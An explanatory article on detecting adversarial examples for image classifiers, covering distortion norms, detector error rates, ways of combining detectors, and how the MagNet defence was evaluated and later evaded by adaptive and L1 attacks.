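# Detecting large-distortion adversarial examples, alone and combined with other detectors

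## Distortion, detectors and what coverage means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, and the alteration is usually slight. For example, an altered photograph of a truck still looks like a truck, but the network labels it a bird. Classifiers that resist such inputs have proved hard to build, so many researchers have tried the seemingly easier approach of leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a detector that rejects suspicious inputs.

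Some detectors flag inputs that look unlike normal data, and in practice these work best when the alteration is large. Others flag inputs that the classifier assigns to a class only weakly or inconsistently, which tends to happen when the alteration is small. Several research groups have tried running both together. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, much of it from two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels.

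### Measuring distortion

Distortion is the size of the change from the original input to the altered one. To measure it, researchers treat an image as a list of numbers (one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour), subtract the original from the altered version, and boil the differences down to a single figure called a norm. The general Lp norm raises each absolute difference to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Four versions are in common use:

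- L0 counts the pixels that changed, whatever the amount.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

As an example, a four-pixel image has brightness values 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Here are three changes to it with the same L1 norm.

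| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, −0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0, +0.1, 0, −0.2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| +0.075 on every pixel | 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

Concentrating the same total change in one pixel gives the lowest L0 and the highest L2 and L-infinity, and spreading it out does the reverse. An attack can therefore be large in one norm and small in another. The size of a norm can also depend on the pixel scale. An L1 norm of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale that many image files use. This is why papers often write L-infinity limits as fractions such as 8/255.

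The L2 norm also depends on image size. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the L2 norm is about 0.9 on an MNIST digit, 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Classifiers also differ in how much change they tolerate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) needed a mean L2 distortion of 2.05 to fool an unprotected MNIST classifier but only 0.169 for an unprotected CIFAR-10 network. An L2 distortion of 2 is therefore typical for MNIST but about twelve times the mean for CIFAR-10, so "large" means little without the dataset, the norm and the scale.

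A large norm does not guarantee that an image looks wrong. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible to people but produces a large Lp distance, because nearly every pixel now holds its neighbour's value. Conversely, removing a few important edges adds little to the norm but can change what people see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched MNIST for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s. A real 7 and a real 9 were only 19.9 apart in L1. Under each of L0, L1 and L2, some pairs of different digits were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

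Studies with human observers indicate roughly where distortion becomes visible, but their results differ. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been attacked. Most people missed L-infinity changes of 1/255 and 2/255, a majority spotted changes of 4/255, and over 80% spotted 8/255. With photographs of faces, the 26 volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) performed at chance level at 4/255, even with the original next to the altered version. The two studies used different attacks as well as different pictures, so the pictures alone may not explain the gap. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six election security experts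 judged noise of 16/255 imperceptible, along with an L2 distortion of 2 and an L1 distortion of 20.

Attacks with the same distortion budget can differ in how altered their images look. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which ten people viewed 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others. Because all 40 images were adversarial and participants had to pick half of them, the four percentages must average 50% and only rank the attacks against one another. The spread is still wide for attacks with the same budget.

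Some researchers now report learned perceptual measures alongside the norms, using a neural network to estimate how different two images look. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average perceptual distance of 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, with the caution that low values do not prove that people would miss the changes. Attackers can apparently make their changes less conspicuous with little loss of success. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), capping the change to any one pixel at 4/255 brought the images from L1 attacks closer to the originals on such measures, while the attacks' success rate fell only from 89.43% to 85.51%.

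### What a detector has to go on

Calculating any of these figures requires the original image, which the attacker or the researcher has. A detector receives only the input, without the original, so it cannot measure the perturbation itself. It can measure only how unusual the input looks or how the classifier behaves on it, and the two kinds of detector correspond to these two measurements.

A large-distortion detector scores how unlike normal data an input looks. One common method trains a network to copy normal images, then measures how badly it copies the input (the reconstruction error). Large perturbations tend to make an image unlike anything in the training data, so they often score high. But small perturbations can also look very unusual. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, re-expressed images as a sum of standard patterns, ordered from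 the most to the least common in the training data, and found that adversarial images varied abnormally in the rare patterns. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on MNIST, they traced the effect to the image borders, which are almost always exactly black in clean images but faintly grey after an attack. The borders of clean images are so uniform that even this tiny change stood out. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, their own attack left no detectable difference.

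A small-distortion detector examines the classifier's response. It usually measures the margin, which is the lead of the predicted class's score over the runner-up's, or tests whether the prediction survives a harmless change to the input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) explains why this can work: an attacker with a limited distortion budget cannot get far past the boundary between two classes, so the wrong class can have only a small lead. Suppose the gap between two scores can shift by at most 2 points per unit of distortion, and the right class starts 3 points ahead. The attacker needs at least 1.5 units to make the scores equal. With a budget of 2 units, the wrong class ends up ahead by at most 1 point.

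The same calculation shows the weakness, because an attacker with a budget of 4 units could give the wrong class a lead of up to 5 points. That is larger than the clean image's lead, so the input would look confidently classified. However, the extra distortion may make the image look unusual. The two kinds of detector are therefore worth pairing, since getting past one should make an attack easier for the other to detect.

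### Thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score, and the defender picks a threshold beyond which an input counts as adversarial. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at that threshold, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial examples flagged. A stricter threshold raises both rates. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) set the threshold without using any adversarial examples. They chose a false-positive rate that the application could tolerate, ran the detector on held-out clean images, and used the strictest threshold that stayed within that rate.

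Papers often report the AUROC instead, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The AUROC is handy for comparisons, but detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the false-positive rate used in practice. For example, one detector might score half of all adversarial examples above every clean input and the other half at random, while a second scores every adversarial example just above the lowest three quarters of clean inputs. Both have an AUROC of 75%, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches about half of the attacks and the second catches none. Carlini and Wagner recommended that papers report at least the detection rate at 1% false positives.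 Even that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms among a million inputs of which 100 are adversarial.

### Attacks and attackers

Four families of attack recur in the experiments. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) gives the formulas for all of them.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.
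- BIM (the basic iterative method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) take many smaller steps of this sort within a fixed distortion limit; PGD starts from a random point inside the limit.
- DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the distortion plus a penalty that keeps falling until the wrong class leads by κ (kappa), the confidence parameter.

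FGSM, BIM and PGD distort the input up to a set limit, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as the wrong class is ahead, so a small-distortion detector should do well against it. A higher κ requires a larger lead, which usually takes more distortion.

What the attacker knows about the detector matters at least as much as the choice of attack. An attacker who is unaware of the detector attacks the classifier alone. A grey-box attacker knows the design of the defence and how the defender trained it, but not the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows the parameters too. These terms are ambiguous because authors also apply them to knowledge of the classifier. In many published tests, the attack is white-box towards the classifier but unaware of the detector. Meng uses "blackbox"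 for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and lacks only the parameters of the defence.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to fool the classifier and get past the detector. The usual method adds a term for the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises. A grey-box attacker can do this using a copy of the defence that they train themselves. Carlini and Wagner tested this on a defence by Grosse and colleagues that retrains a digit classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". They split the training data in half, trained one copy of the defence on each half, and attacked one copy to fool the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 in the same experiment without the defence.

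### Combining detectors

The simplest way to combine detectors is the OR rule, which rejects an input if any detector flags it. The detectors' individual error rates set bounds on the combined rates. If two detectors each flag 5% of normal inputs, their combined false-positive rate is between 5%, when they flag the same inputs, and 10%, when they never overlap. If their errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. An attack gets through only when both detectors miss it, so if one misses 20% of a set of attacks and the other misses 30%, the pair misses between 0% and 20%, or 6% if the misses are independent.

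| | Detector A | Detector B | A or B, possible range | A or B, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5–10% | 9.75% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 30% | 0–20% | 6% |

This comparison unfairly favors the OR rule, because the pair rejects up to twice as many normal inputs as either detector alone. To guarantee a total false positive rate of at most 5%, the defender has to limit each detector to 2.5%, and each will then miss more attacks. Adding more detectors lowers this limit further. Carlini and Wagner tested a scheme by Li and colleagues that runs a chain of simple detectors on successive layers of a network and accepts an input only if all of them do. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first detector caught 62% of adversarial examples on MNIST with 37% false positives. The whole chain flagged 92% of normal MNIST images and 98% of normal CIFAR-10 images.

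The 6% in the table is also doubtful, because it assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent on a particular batch of attacks. Detectors with opposite blind spots can miss fewer than 6% of attacks when the distortion is either very small or very large. An adaptive attacker searches for the inputs that both detectors miss, whatever the average miss rate is.

The layers can also run in series, so that each handles only what the previous one let through. If every layer can only reject, and all of them work on the same input, the result is the same as the OR rule and the only gain is speed, since obvious cases never reach the slower layer. The series becomes a different defence if a layer alters the input before passing it on. In *MagNet*, for example, images that pass the detectors go through a network that moves them slightly towards normal data before the classifier labels them.

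In learned fusion, a trained model combines several scores or signals into one verdict. It can use patterns that the OR rule ignores, such as two scores that are each slightly high. If its training examples include attacks, however, it depends on those examples. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) trained a small detector on artificial data with adversarial points from one attack objective and tested it on points from another. Its accuracy dropped from 87% to 63%, and from 71% to 62% when the objectives were swapped. That was a single detector on a toy problem, but a fusion model that learns from attacks could fail in the same way.

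### Two measures of coverage

Coverage is the range of attacks and distortion sizes that a defence stops at a stated false-positive rate. One measure of it is the *flagged share*, the percentage of a fixed set of adversarial examples that the defence flags. The other is the *evasion distortion*, the smallest distortion at which an adaptive attacker gets past the classifier and all the detectors together.

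A hypothetical example shows how the flagged share can rise much more than the evasion distortion. A researcher collects 1,000 adversarial examples, half with a distortion of 1 and half with a distortion of 4. A large-distortion detector flags all those at 4 and none at 1, so the flagged share is 50%. The researcher adds a small-distortion detector, which flags the other 500 because the wrong class leads only slightly in each, and the flagged share rises to 100%. But suppose an attacker who knows about the new detector raises κ until the lead looks normal, and this takes a distortion of 1.2, which is too small for the large-distortion detector to flag. The flagged share has doubled, but the evasion distortion has risen by only a fifth. If the larger lead had required a distortion of 4, the large-distortion detector would have caught the attack, and the combination would have been worthwhile.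 Its value depends on how much distortion the larger lead requires, which the flagged share does not measure.

Grosse and colleagues retrained a digit classifier to flag adversarial examples, and it caught 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner examples from an attacker unaware of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

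Granese and colleagues use a stricter version of the flagged share. They run many attacks on each image within one norm and distortion limit, discard those that fail to fool the classifier, and count the image as detected only if the detector flags all the rest. If a detector flags each of three attacks 90% of the time, its stricter score can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Detectors that suit only one attack score lower on this measure. However, the set of attacks is still fixed in advance, and an attack on one detector may be weak evidence of how well the combined detectors work. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024), which presents a framework for aggregating detectors, therefore includes attacks on the classifier and all the detectors at once, as well as on the detectors one by one.

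Combining detectors is meant to increase the distortion an attacker needs to evade detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested in 2016 that an attacker might manipulate any single statistic, but that a collection of imperfect detectors would force perturbations to become more and more conspicuous. They had some evidence from one detector on CIFAR-10. When they required adversarial images to produce class probabilities about as lopsided as those of clean images, the mean L2 distortion rose from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82, depending on how strict the requirement was, and between 17% and 37% of attempts failed. Distortion did not rise consistently with strictness. The experiment supports the idea, but it used no second detector and so did not test whether combining detectors increases distortion.

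Later results for single detectors were mixed. Of the detectors Carlini and Wagner evaded on CIFAR-10, the hardest to evade checks whether predictions hold steady when parts of the network are switched off at random. Evading it raised the L2 distortion about fivefold, to 1.1, but the images still looked unaltered. On MNIST, evading a detector that compares an input's internal features with those of training images raised the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, which is enough for people to begin to notice the changes. Forcing an attacker to use more distortion is most useful when a person or another detector would notice the change.

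*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to check large claims of this sort. It counts a defence as robust on an image at distance ε if the defence labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. One can turn any such defence into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at ε/2. Given an altered image within ε/2 of the original, the new classifier uses the defence's label if there is one. If the defence rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of that image for an input the defence accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is in range and the defence accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of the original, so its label must be correct.

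The search is far too slow to run in practice. Tramèr argues that a very robust classifier, even a slow one, would still be surprising, because robust classification seems to be limited by a lack of data and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. A claim that a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier that gets 90% right at 4/255, when the best result at the time was about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. The proof makes no assumption about how a defence rejects inputs, so it applies to combinations of detectors as well as to single ones.

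## MagNet: detecting large perturbations by reconstruction error

MagNet is an add-on defence for image classifiers that Meng and Chen published in 2017. It leaves the classifier unchanged, uses only its output, and needs no adversarial examples for training. Its main part is a detector for large distortions, which measures how badly a neural network copies the input. Other parts deal with perturbations too small for that detector, so MagNet was an early attempt to cover both large and small perturbations.

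MagNet assumes that normal data occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image took a random value, the result would almost never look like a digit. Many researchers suppose that the images that do look like digits lie on or near a much smaller surface, called a manifold, and that adversarial examples lie off it. Meng and Chen reasoned that a classifier can go wrong far from the manifold because it has to choose a label even though none is right. It can also go wrong close to the manifold, where there is a right label, because the training data provide little information about that region and the classifier may generalise badly. MagNet rejects the distant inputs and tries to repair the nearby ones. The name refers to a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

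### How the parts work

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its first half, the encoder, turns the image into an internal representation, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that representation. Meng and Chen trained theirs on normal images only, minimising the average squared difference between each image and its copy. The copies are imperfect, but they should be better for images that resemble the training data. The reconstruction error measures how bad a copy is:

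E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

Here x is the image, ae(x) is the autoencoder's copy and the bars stand for a norm. If a four-pixel image has values 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and its copy has 0.22, 0.49, 0.68 and 0.86, the error is 0.09 in L1 and 0.05 in L2. For MNIST, Meng and Chen used an L1 detector and an L2 detector, to catch both concentrated and spread-out errors. For CIFAR-10 they used a single L1 detector.

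The defender sets the threshold on clean validation images. On MNIST, each detector could reject at most 0.1% of the 5,000 validation images, or five images, so the threshold depends on a few poorly reconstructed digits. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5%.

A small perturbation may barely change the reconstruction error, so MagNet has another kind of detector that also uses the classifier. It runs the classifier on the input and on the autoencoder's copy, then compares the two sets of class probabilities. These should be similar for a normal image, but Meng and Chen observed that they can differ a lot for an adversarial image, even when the copy looks close to the original. This is a small-distortion detector because it tests whether a change that should be harmless alters the classifier's output.

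It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

where each sum runs over the classes. It is zero when P and Q are identical. One practical problem is that classifiers usually give the top class a probability very close to 1, which hides real differences between the underlying scores. Meng and Chen therefore divided the scores by a number called the temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities. For example, suppose there are two classes, and the predicted class leads by 20 points on the input but by only 8 on the copy. With T = 1, both leads become probabilities above 99.9% and the divergence is about 0.0001. With T = 10, the probabilities are 88% and 69% and the divergence is 0.028, more than 200 times as large.

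Low temperatures worked better against attacks with a low κ, and high temperatures against those with a high κ. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used two of these detectors, with T = 10 and T = 40, and allowed each 1% false positives. They used none on MNIST, where the reconstruction-error detectors seemed to be enough. MagNet rejects an image if any of its detectors flags it (the OR rule), so on CIFAR-10 it could reject at most 2.5% of the validation images.

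Images that pass the detectors go to the reformer, which is also an autoencoder. The classifier then labels the reformer's copy instead of the original image. The copy should be closer to normal data than the input, so it should lose some of a small perturbation. MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean test images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

### Results against attackers unaware of MagNet

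Meng and Chen first ran attacks that targeted only the classifier. In the table below, the figure before each arrow is the share of attacked images that the classifier labelled correctly on its own, and the figure after it is the share that MagNet either rejected or labelled correctly. Perturbation limits are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST limit | MNIST, without → with MagNet | CIFAR-10 limit | CIFAR-10, without → with MagNet |
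|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity | 0.005 | 96.8% → 100.0% | 0.025 | 46.0% → 99.9% |
| FGSM, L-infinity | 0.010 | 91.1% → 100.0% | 0.050 | 40.5% → 100.0% |
| BIM, L-infinity | 0.005 | 95.2% → 100.0% | 0.010 | 28.6% → 96.0% |
| BIM, L-infinity | 0.010 | 72.0% → 100.0% | 0.025 | 11.1% → 99.9% |
| BIM, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7% → 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% → 76.3% |
| BIM, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6% → 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% → 83.3% |
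| DeepFool, L-infinity | – | 19.1% → 99.4% | – | 4.5% → 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | – | 0.0% → 99.5% | – | 0.0% → 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | – | 0.0% → 99.8% | – | 0.0% → 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | – | 0.0% → 92.0% | – | 0.0% → 77.5% |

The first six MNIST results are weak evidence that MagNet works, because the unprotected classifier still got between 72% and 97% of the images right under those attacks. The last four are better tests, and MagNet did well on them, though noticeably less well on the L0 attack, which changes few pixels but can change them a lot.

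The CIFAR-10 results show the detector's bias towards large perturbations. When the L2 limit for BIM rose from 0.25 to 0.50, the unprotected classifier's accuracy fell from 18.4% to 6.6%, but accuracy with MagNet rose from 76.3% to 83.3%. The same happened with BIM under L-infinity, so an attacker facing MagNet would do better with smaller perturbations.

Meng and Chen also varied κ in the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. MagNet stopped more than 99% of the examples at every setting on MNIST and more than 80% at every setting on CIFAR-10, with a dip in the middle of the CIFAR-10 range. At low κ, the perturbations were small, and the reformer removed enough of them for the classifier to recover the right label. At high κ, the reformer failed, but the perturbations were large enough for the detectors to catch. In between, the reformer was becoming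 less effective and the detectors did not yet work well. Meng and Chen called this a window of opportunity for the attacker.

### Why reconstruction error misses small perturbations

A short calculation shows that a detector of this kind must have a blind spot around most normal images. Suppose that when the input changes, the autoencoder's copy changes by at most K times as much, for some constant K. An attacker adds a perturbation d to an image x. The difference between the new image and its copy splits into three pieces:

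(x + d) − ae(x + d) = [x − ae(x)] + d + [ae(x) − ae(x + d)]

The norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms. The first piece has norm E(x), the second ‖d‖, and the third at most K‖d‖. So

E(x + d) ≤ E(x) + (1 + K)‖d‖

If the detector rejects an image once its error reaches t, a perturbation with a norm below (t − E(x)) / (1 + K) cannot trigger it. For example, if a clean image has an error of 1.0, the threshold is 1.8 and K = 1, the limit is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, so every perturbation with a norm below 0.4 goes undetected.

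A perturbation of size 0.4 reaches the threshold only if all three pieces point the same way, which requires the copy to move in the opposite direction to the input. A more natural case is an autoencoder that leaves the perturbation out of the copy altogether. If the perturbation is also at right angles to the existing error, the new L2 error is √(1.0² + ‖d‖²). Reaching 1.8 then takes a distortion of about 1.5, while a distortion of 0.4 raises the error only to 1.08. If the autoencoder instead copied the perturbation perfectly, the error would stay at 1.0 however large the perturbation was.

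The amount of distortion guaranteed to go undetected also varies from image to image. With the same threshold and K, it is 0.65 for an image with a clean reconstruction error of 0.5, but only 0.1 for an image with an error of 1.6. Attackers who can choose their starting image will prefer ones that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

Lowering t would catch smaller perturbations, but t must stay above the errors of nearly all clean images, and those errors vary. A plain background, for example, is easier to copy than a cluttered one. Suppose clean errors follow a bell curve around 1.0, with 1% of them above 1.8. A perturbation of 0.1 adds at most 0.2 to the error, so the defender must lower t to 1.2 to have any chance of catching one on a typical image. The detector would then reject about 28% of clean images. It would still miss most perturbations of that size, because few of them raise the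 error by the full 0.2.

Detectors that learn from adversarial examples can have a similar problem. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to separate normal images from attacked ones. According to Meng and Chen, this detector could not detect weak perturbations when trained on strong ones, and it flagged many normal images when trained on weak ones.

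Metzen and colleagues describe the first of these failures, but they say that training on weak perturbations and testing on strong ones "works reasonably well". They measured this by accuracy on an equal mix of normal and attacked images, which does not give the false-positive rate separately. They also found an exception on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A detector trained on the weakest version of one L2 attack did no better than chance, while one trained on the same attack at three times the distortion identified the weak version with 78% accuracy. They concluded that the weak perturbations were detectable in principle but hard to learn from.

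### Carlini and Wagner's grey-box test

Meng and Chen claimed only that MagNet could withstand grey-box attackers, who lack its parameters. When they used the parameters to aim the Carlini-Wagner attack directly at the reformer, every resulting example fooled it. To keep the parameters unpredictable, they trained eight autoencoders together, with a penalty for resembling one another, and had MagNet pick one at random as the reformer. They compared this to a cipher, whose security depends on a secret key rather than a secret method.

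In their test, examples made against one of the eight autoencoders nearly always fooled the classifier when MagNet used the same one. When MagNet used a different one, the classifier labelled more than 90% of them correctly. When MagNet chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%.

That was a mild test of the claim. Meng and Chen removed the detectors for this test because the published attack could handle only one network at a time. They set κ to 0, which produces the examples least likely to transfer to another model. Each example also targeted a single autoencoder, although a grey-box attacker could train many and attack them all together.

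Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did exactly that. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use. Then they searched for the altered image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier term) + d · (detector term)

The norm is L2, and the attack adjusts the weights c and d as it runs. The classifier term sums, over all the reformers, how far the target class falls short of a lead of κ. The detector term sums how far each detector's score exceeds its threshold. An image that satisfies both terms gets past every local detector and fools the classifier behind every local reformer, so it is likely to work on autoencoders the attacker has never seen.

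Carlini and Wagner gave the examples some room for error by setting κ to 1 and by setting their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, compared with the 0.1% that Meng and Chen allowed on MNIST. An example that narrowly passed the stricter copies would probably pass the real detectors more easily. The attackers never used the defender's parameters, so the test stayed within the limits of the original claim.

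| | Mean L2 distortion, unprotected | Mean L2 distortion, MagNet | Increase | Attack success against MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% | 100% |

The results cover the first 1,000 test images, each with a random wrong class as the target. An attacker who will accept any wrong class usually needs less distortion. Carlini and Wagner used a single group of settings without tuning them, and they expected that a better search would lower the distortion further. The published MagNet code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so they rebuilt it from the description in the paper.

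MagNet forced attackers to use more distortion, but not enough to make the changes conspicuous. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distortion of 0.45 is a change of about 2/255 per value. Most people in Redgrave and Czajka's study missed changes of that size, though in larger photographs and from a different attack. On MNIST, the distortion of 2.25 is well below the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner, in their study of other detectors, thought changes began to be noticeable. For MagNet, therefore, a "large" perturbation is one that is large compared with the very small distortion an attacker needs.

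The two measures of coverage also gave very different results in this test. On MNIST, the share of Carlini-Wagner examples that MagNet stopped rose from zero to over 99% at every κ tested, while the distortion needed to evade it rose by about a third. Other combined defences have since failed in much the same way when attackers targeted all their parts together.

The reformer is a weak point too. Carlini and Wagner tested a related defence, APE-GAN, which uses a different kind of network to move inputs back towards normal data. The network enlarged the perturbation, increasing the attacked images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8 and darkening faint lines in the attacked digits. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) describes a related weakness in standard denoisers, where the noise left after cleaning grows as it passes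 through the classifier's layers.

### L1 attacks

Carlini and Wagner assumed that the attacker knew MagNet was in use, but Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that an attacker could beat it without knowing this. They used the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 term, weighted by β, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. At each step, the attack cancels any pixel change no bigger than β and shrinks the others by β. This removes small changes that contribute little and leaves the perturbation concentrated in the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

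Lu and colleagues made adversarial examples against the unprotected classifier, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, and then passed them to MagNet. At the best settings, the elastic-net attack succeeded about 90% of the time on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The elastic-net attack worked best at κ = 15. On MNIST, they also found that the reformer became less effective at κ between 10 and 20, before the detectors became effective enough to compensate. MagNet's weaker results against L0 attacks had already suggested that it might struggle with concentrated changes.

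Lu and colleagues then strengthened MagNet, partly on Meng's suggestions. They added the two divergence detectors that the MNIST version lacked and increased the autoencoders' filters per layer from 3 to 256.

| MNIST version of MagNet | Best success rate of the L1 attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 90.2% | 99.13% |
| With two divergence detectors | 55.6% | 97.75% |
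| With larger autoencoders | 94.3% | 99.24% |
| With both changes | 66.3% | 97.55% |

Adding small-distortion detectors to a large-distortion detector cut the attack's success rate by about 35 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.4 points. However, more than half of the attacks still succeeded, and none had been designed to evade the added detectors. Larger autoencoders helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack but not against the L1 attack. This may be because an autoencoder that reproduces images more faithfully also reproduces more of the perturbation, which keeps the reconstruction error low. On CIFAR-10, where the standard version already has divergence detectors, enlarging the autoencoders raised the L1 attack's best success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%.

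Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published results, even with the original training settings, so all their numbers describe versions they trained themselves. Their CIFAR-10 version stopped only 48% of Carlini-Wagner examples at its worst κ, whereas Meng and Chen had reported more than 80% at every κ. Some of the distortions in their MNIST results also cannot be right as printed, because the L1 values are smaller than the L2 values, which is mathematically impossible. The success rates still show that L1 attacks get past MagNet, but the distortion values don't reliably show how much distortion those attacks need.

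### Reconstruction error since 2025

MagNet still appears as a baseline for new detectors. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested it on CIFAR-10 against 13 types of attack. They used only the L1 reconstruction error, at a setting that allows 15% false positives, and measured how accurately it classified inputs as clean or adversarial. Accuracy was 81.0% against PGD, 74.1% against AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), 57.3% against visible patches and 56.7% against Carlini-Wagner. For eight of the other attacks, it was between 44% and 55%, about what guessing would achieve if half the inputs were adversarial.

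One of those eight was FGSM, at 44.7%. Meng and Chen reported at least 99.9% for FGSM on the same dataset, but their figure includes images that the reformer repaired, and they used different classifiers and settings. Kaul and colleagues were also testing MagNet as a competitor to their own method, and their version lacked its divergence detectors. Their results are therefore a fair measure of reconstruction error alone but understate how well MagNet as a whole performs.

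Performance also depended heavily on the classifier under attack. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. Against PGD, MagNet scored 0.78 when the classifier was a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, but 0.01 when it was a vision transformer. Kaul and colleagues found F1 scores of 0.02 or less for all six attacks on the transformer. Reconstruction error does not involve the classifier, so the gap must come from the attacked images or the set-up.

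Newer detectors use stronger networks to reconstruct the image. ContraNet guides its reconstruction with the predicted class, but according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, it does not scale to the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Other detectors add noise to the image and then remove it with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. In *DiffDefense* (2023), the reconstruction error separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square (an attack that only queries the classifier). For two other attacks, which were plotted separately, the curves varied with the number of diffusion steps. These results are promising for standard attacks, but so were MagNet's first results, and a high AUROC does not show how well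 a detector works when the attacker also tries to keep the reconstruction error low.

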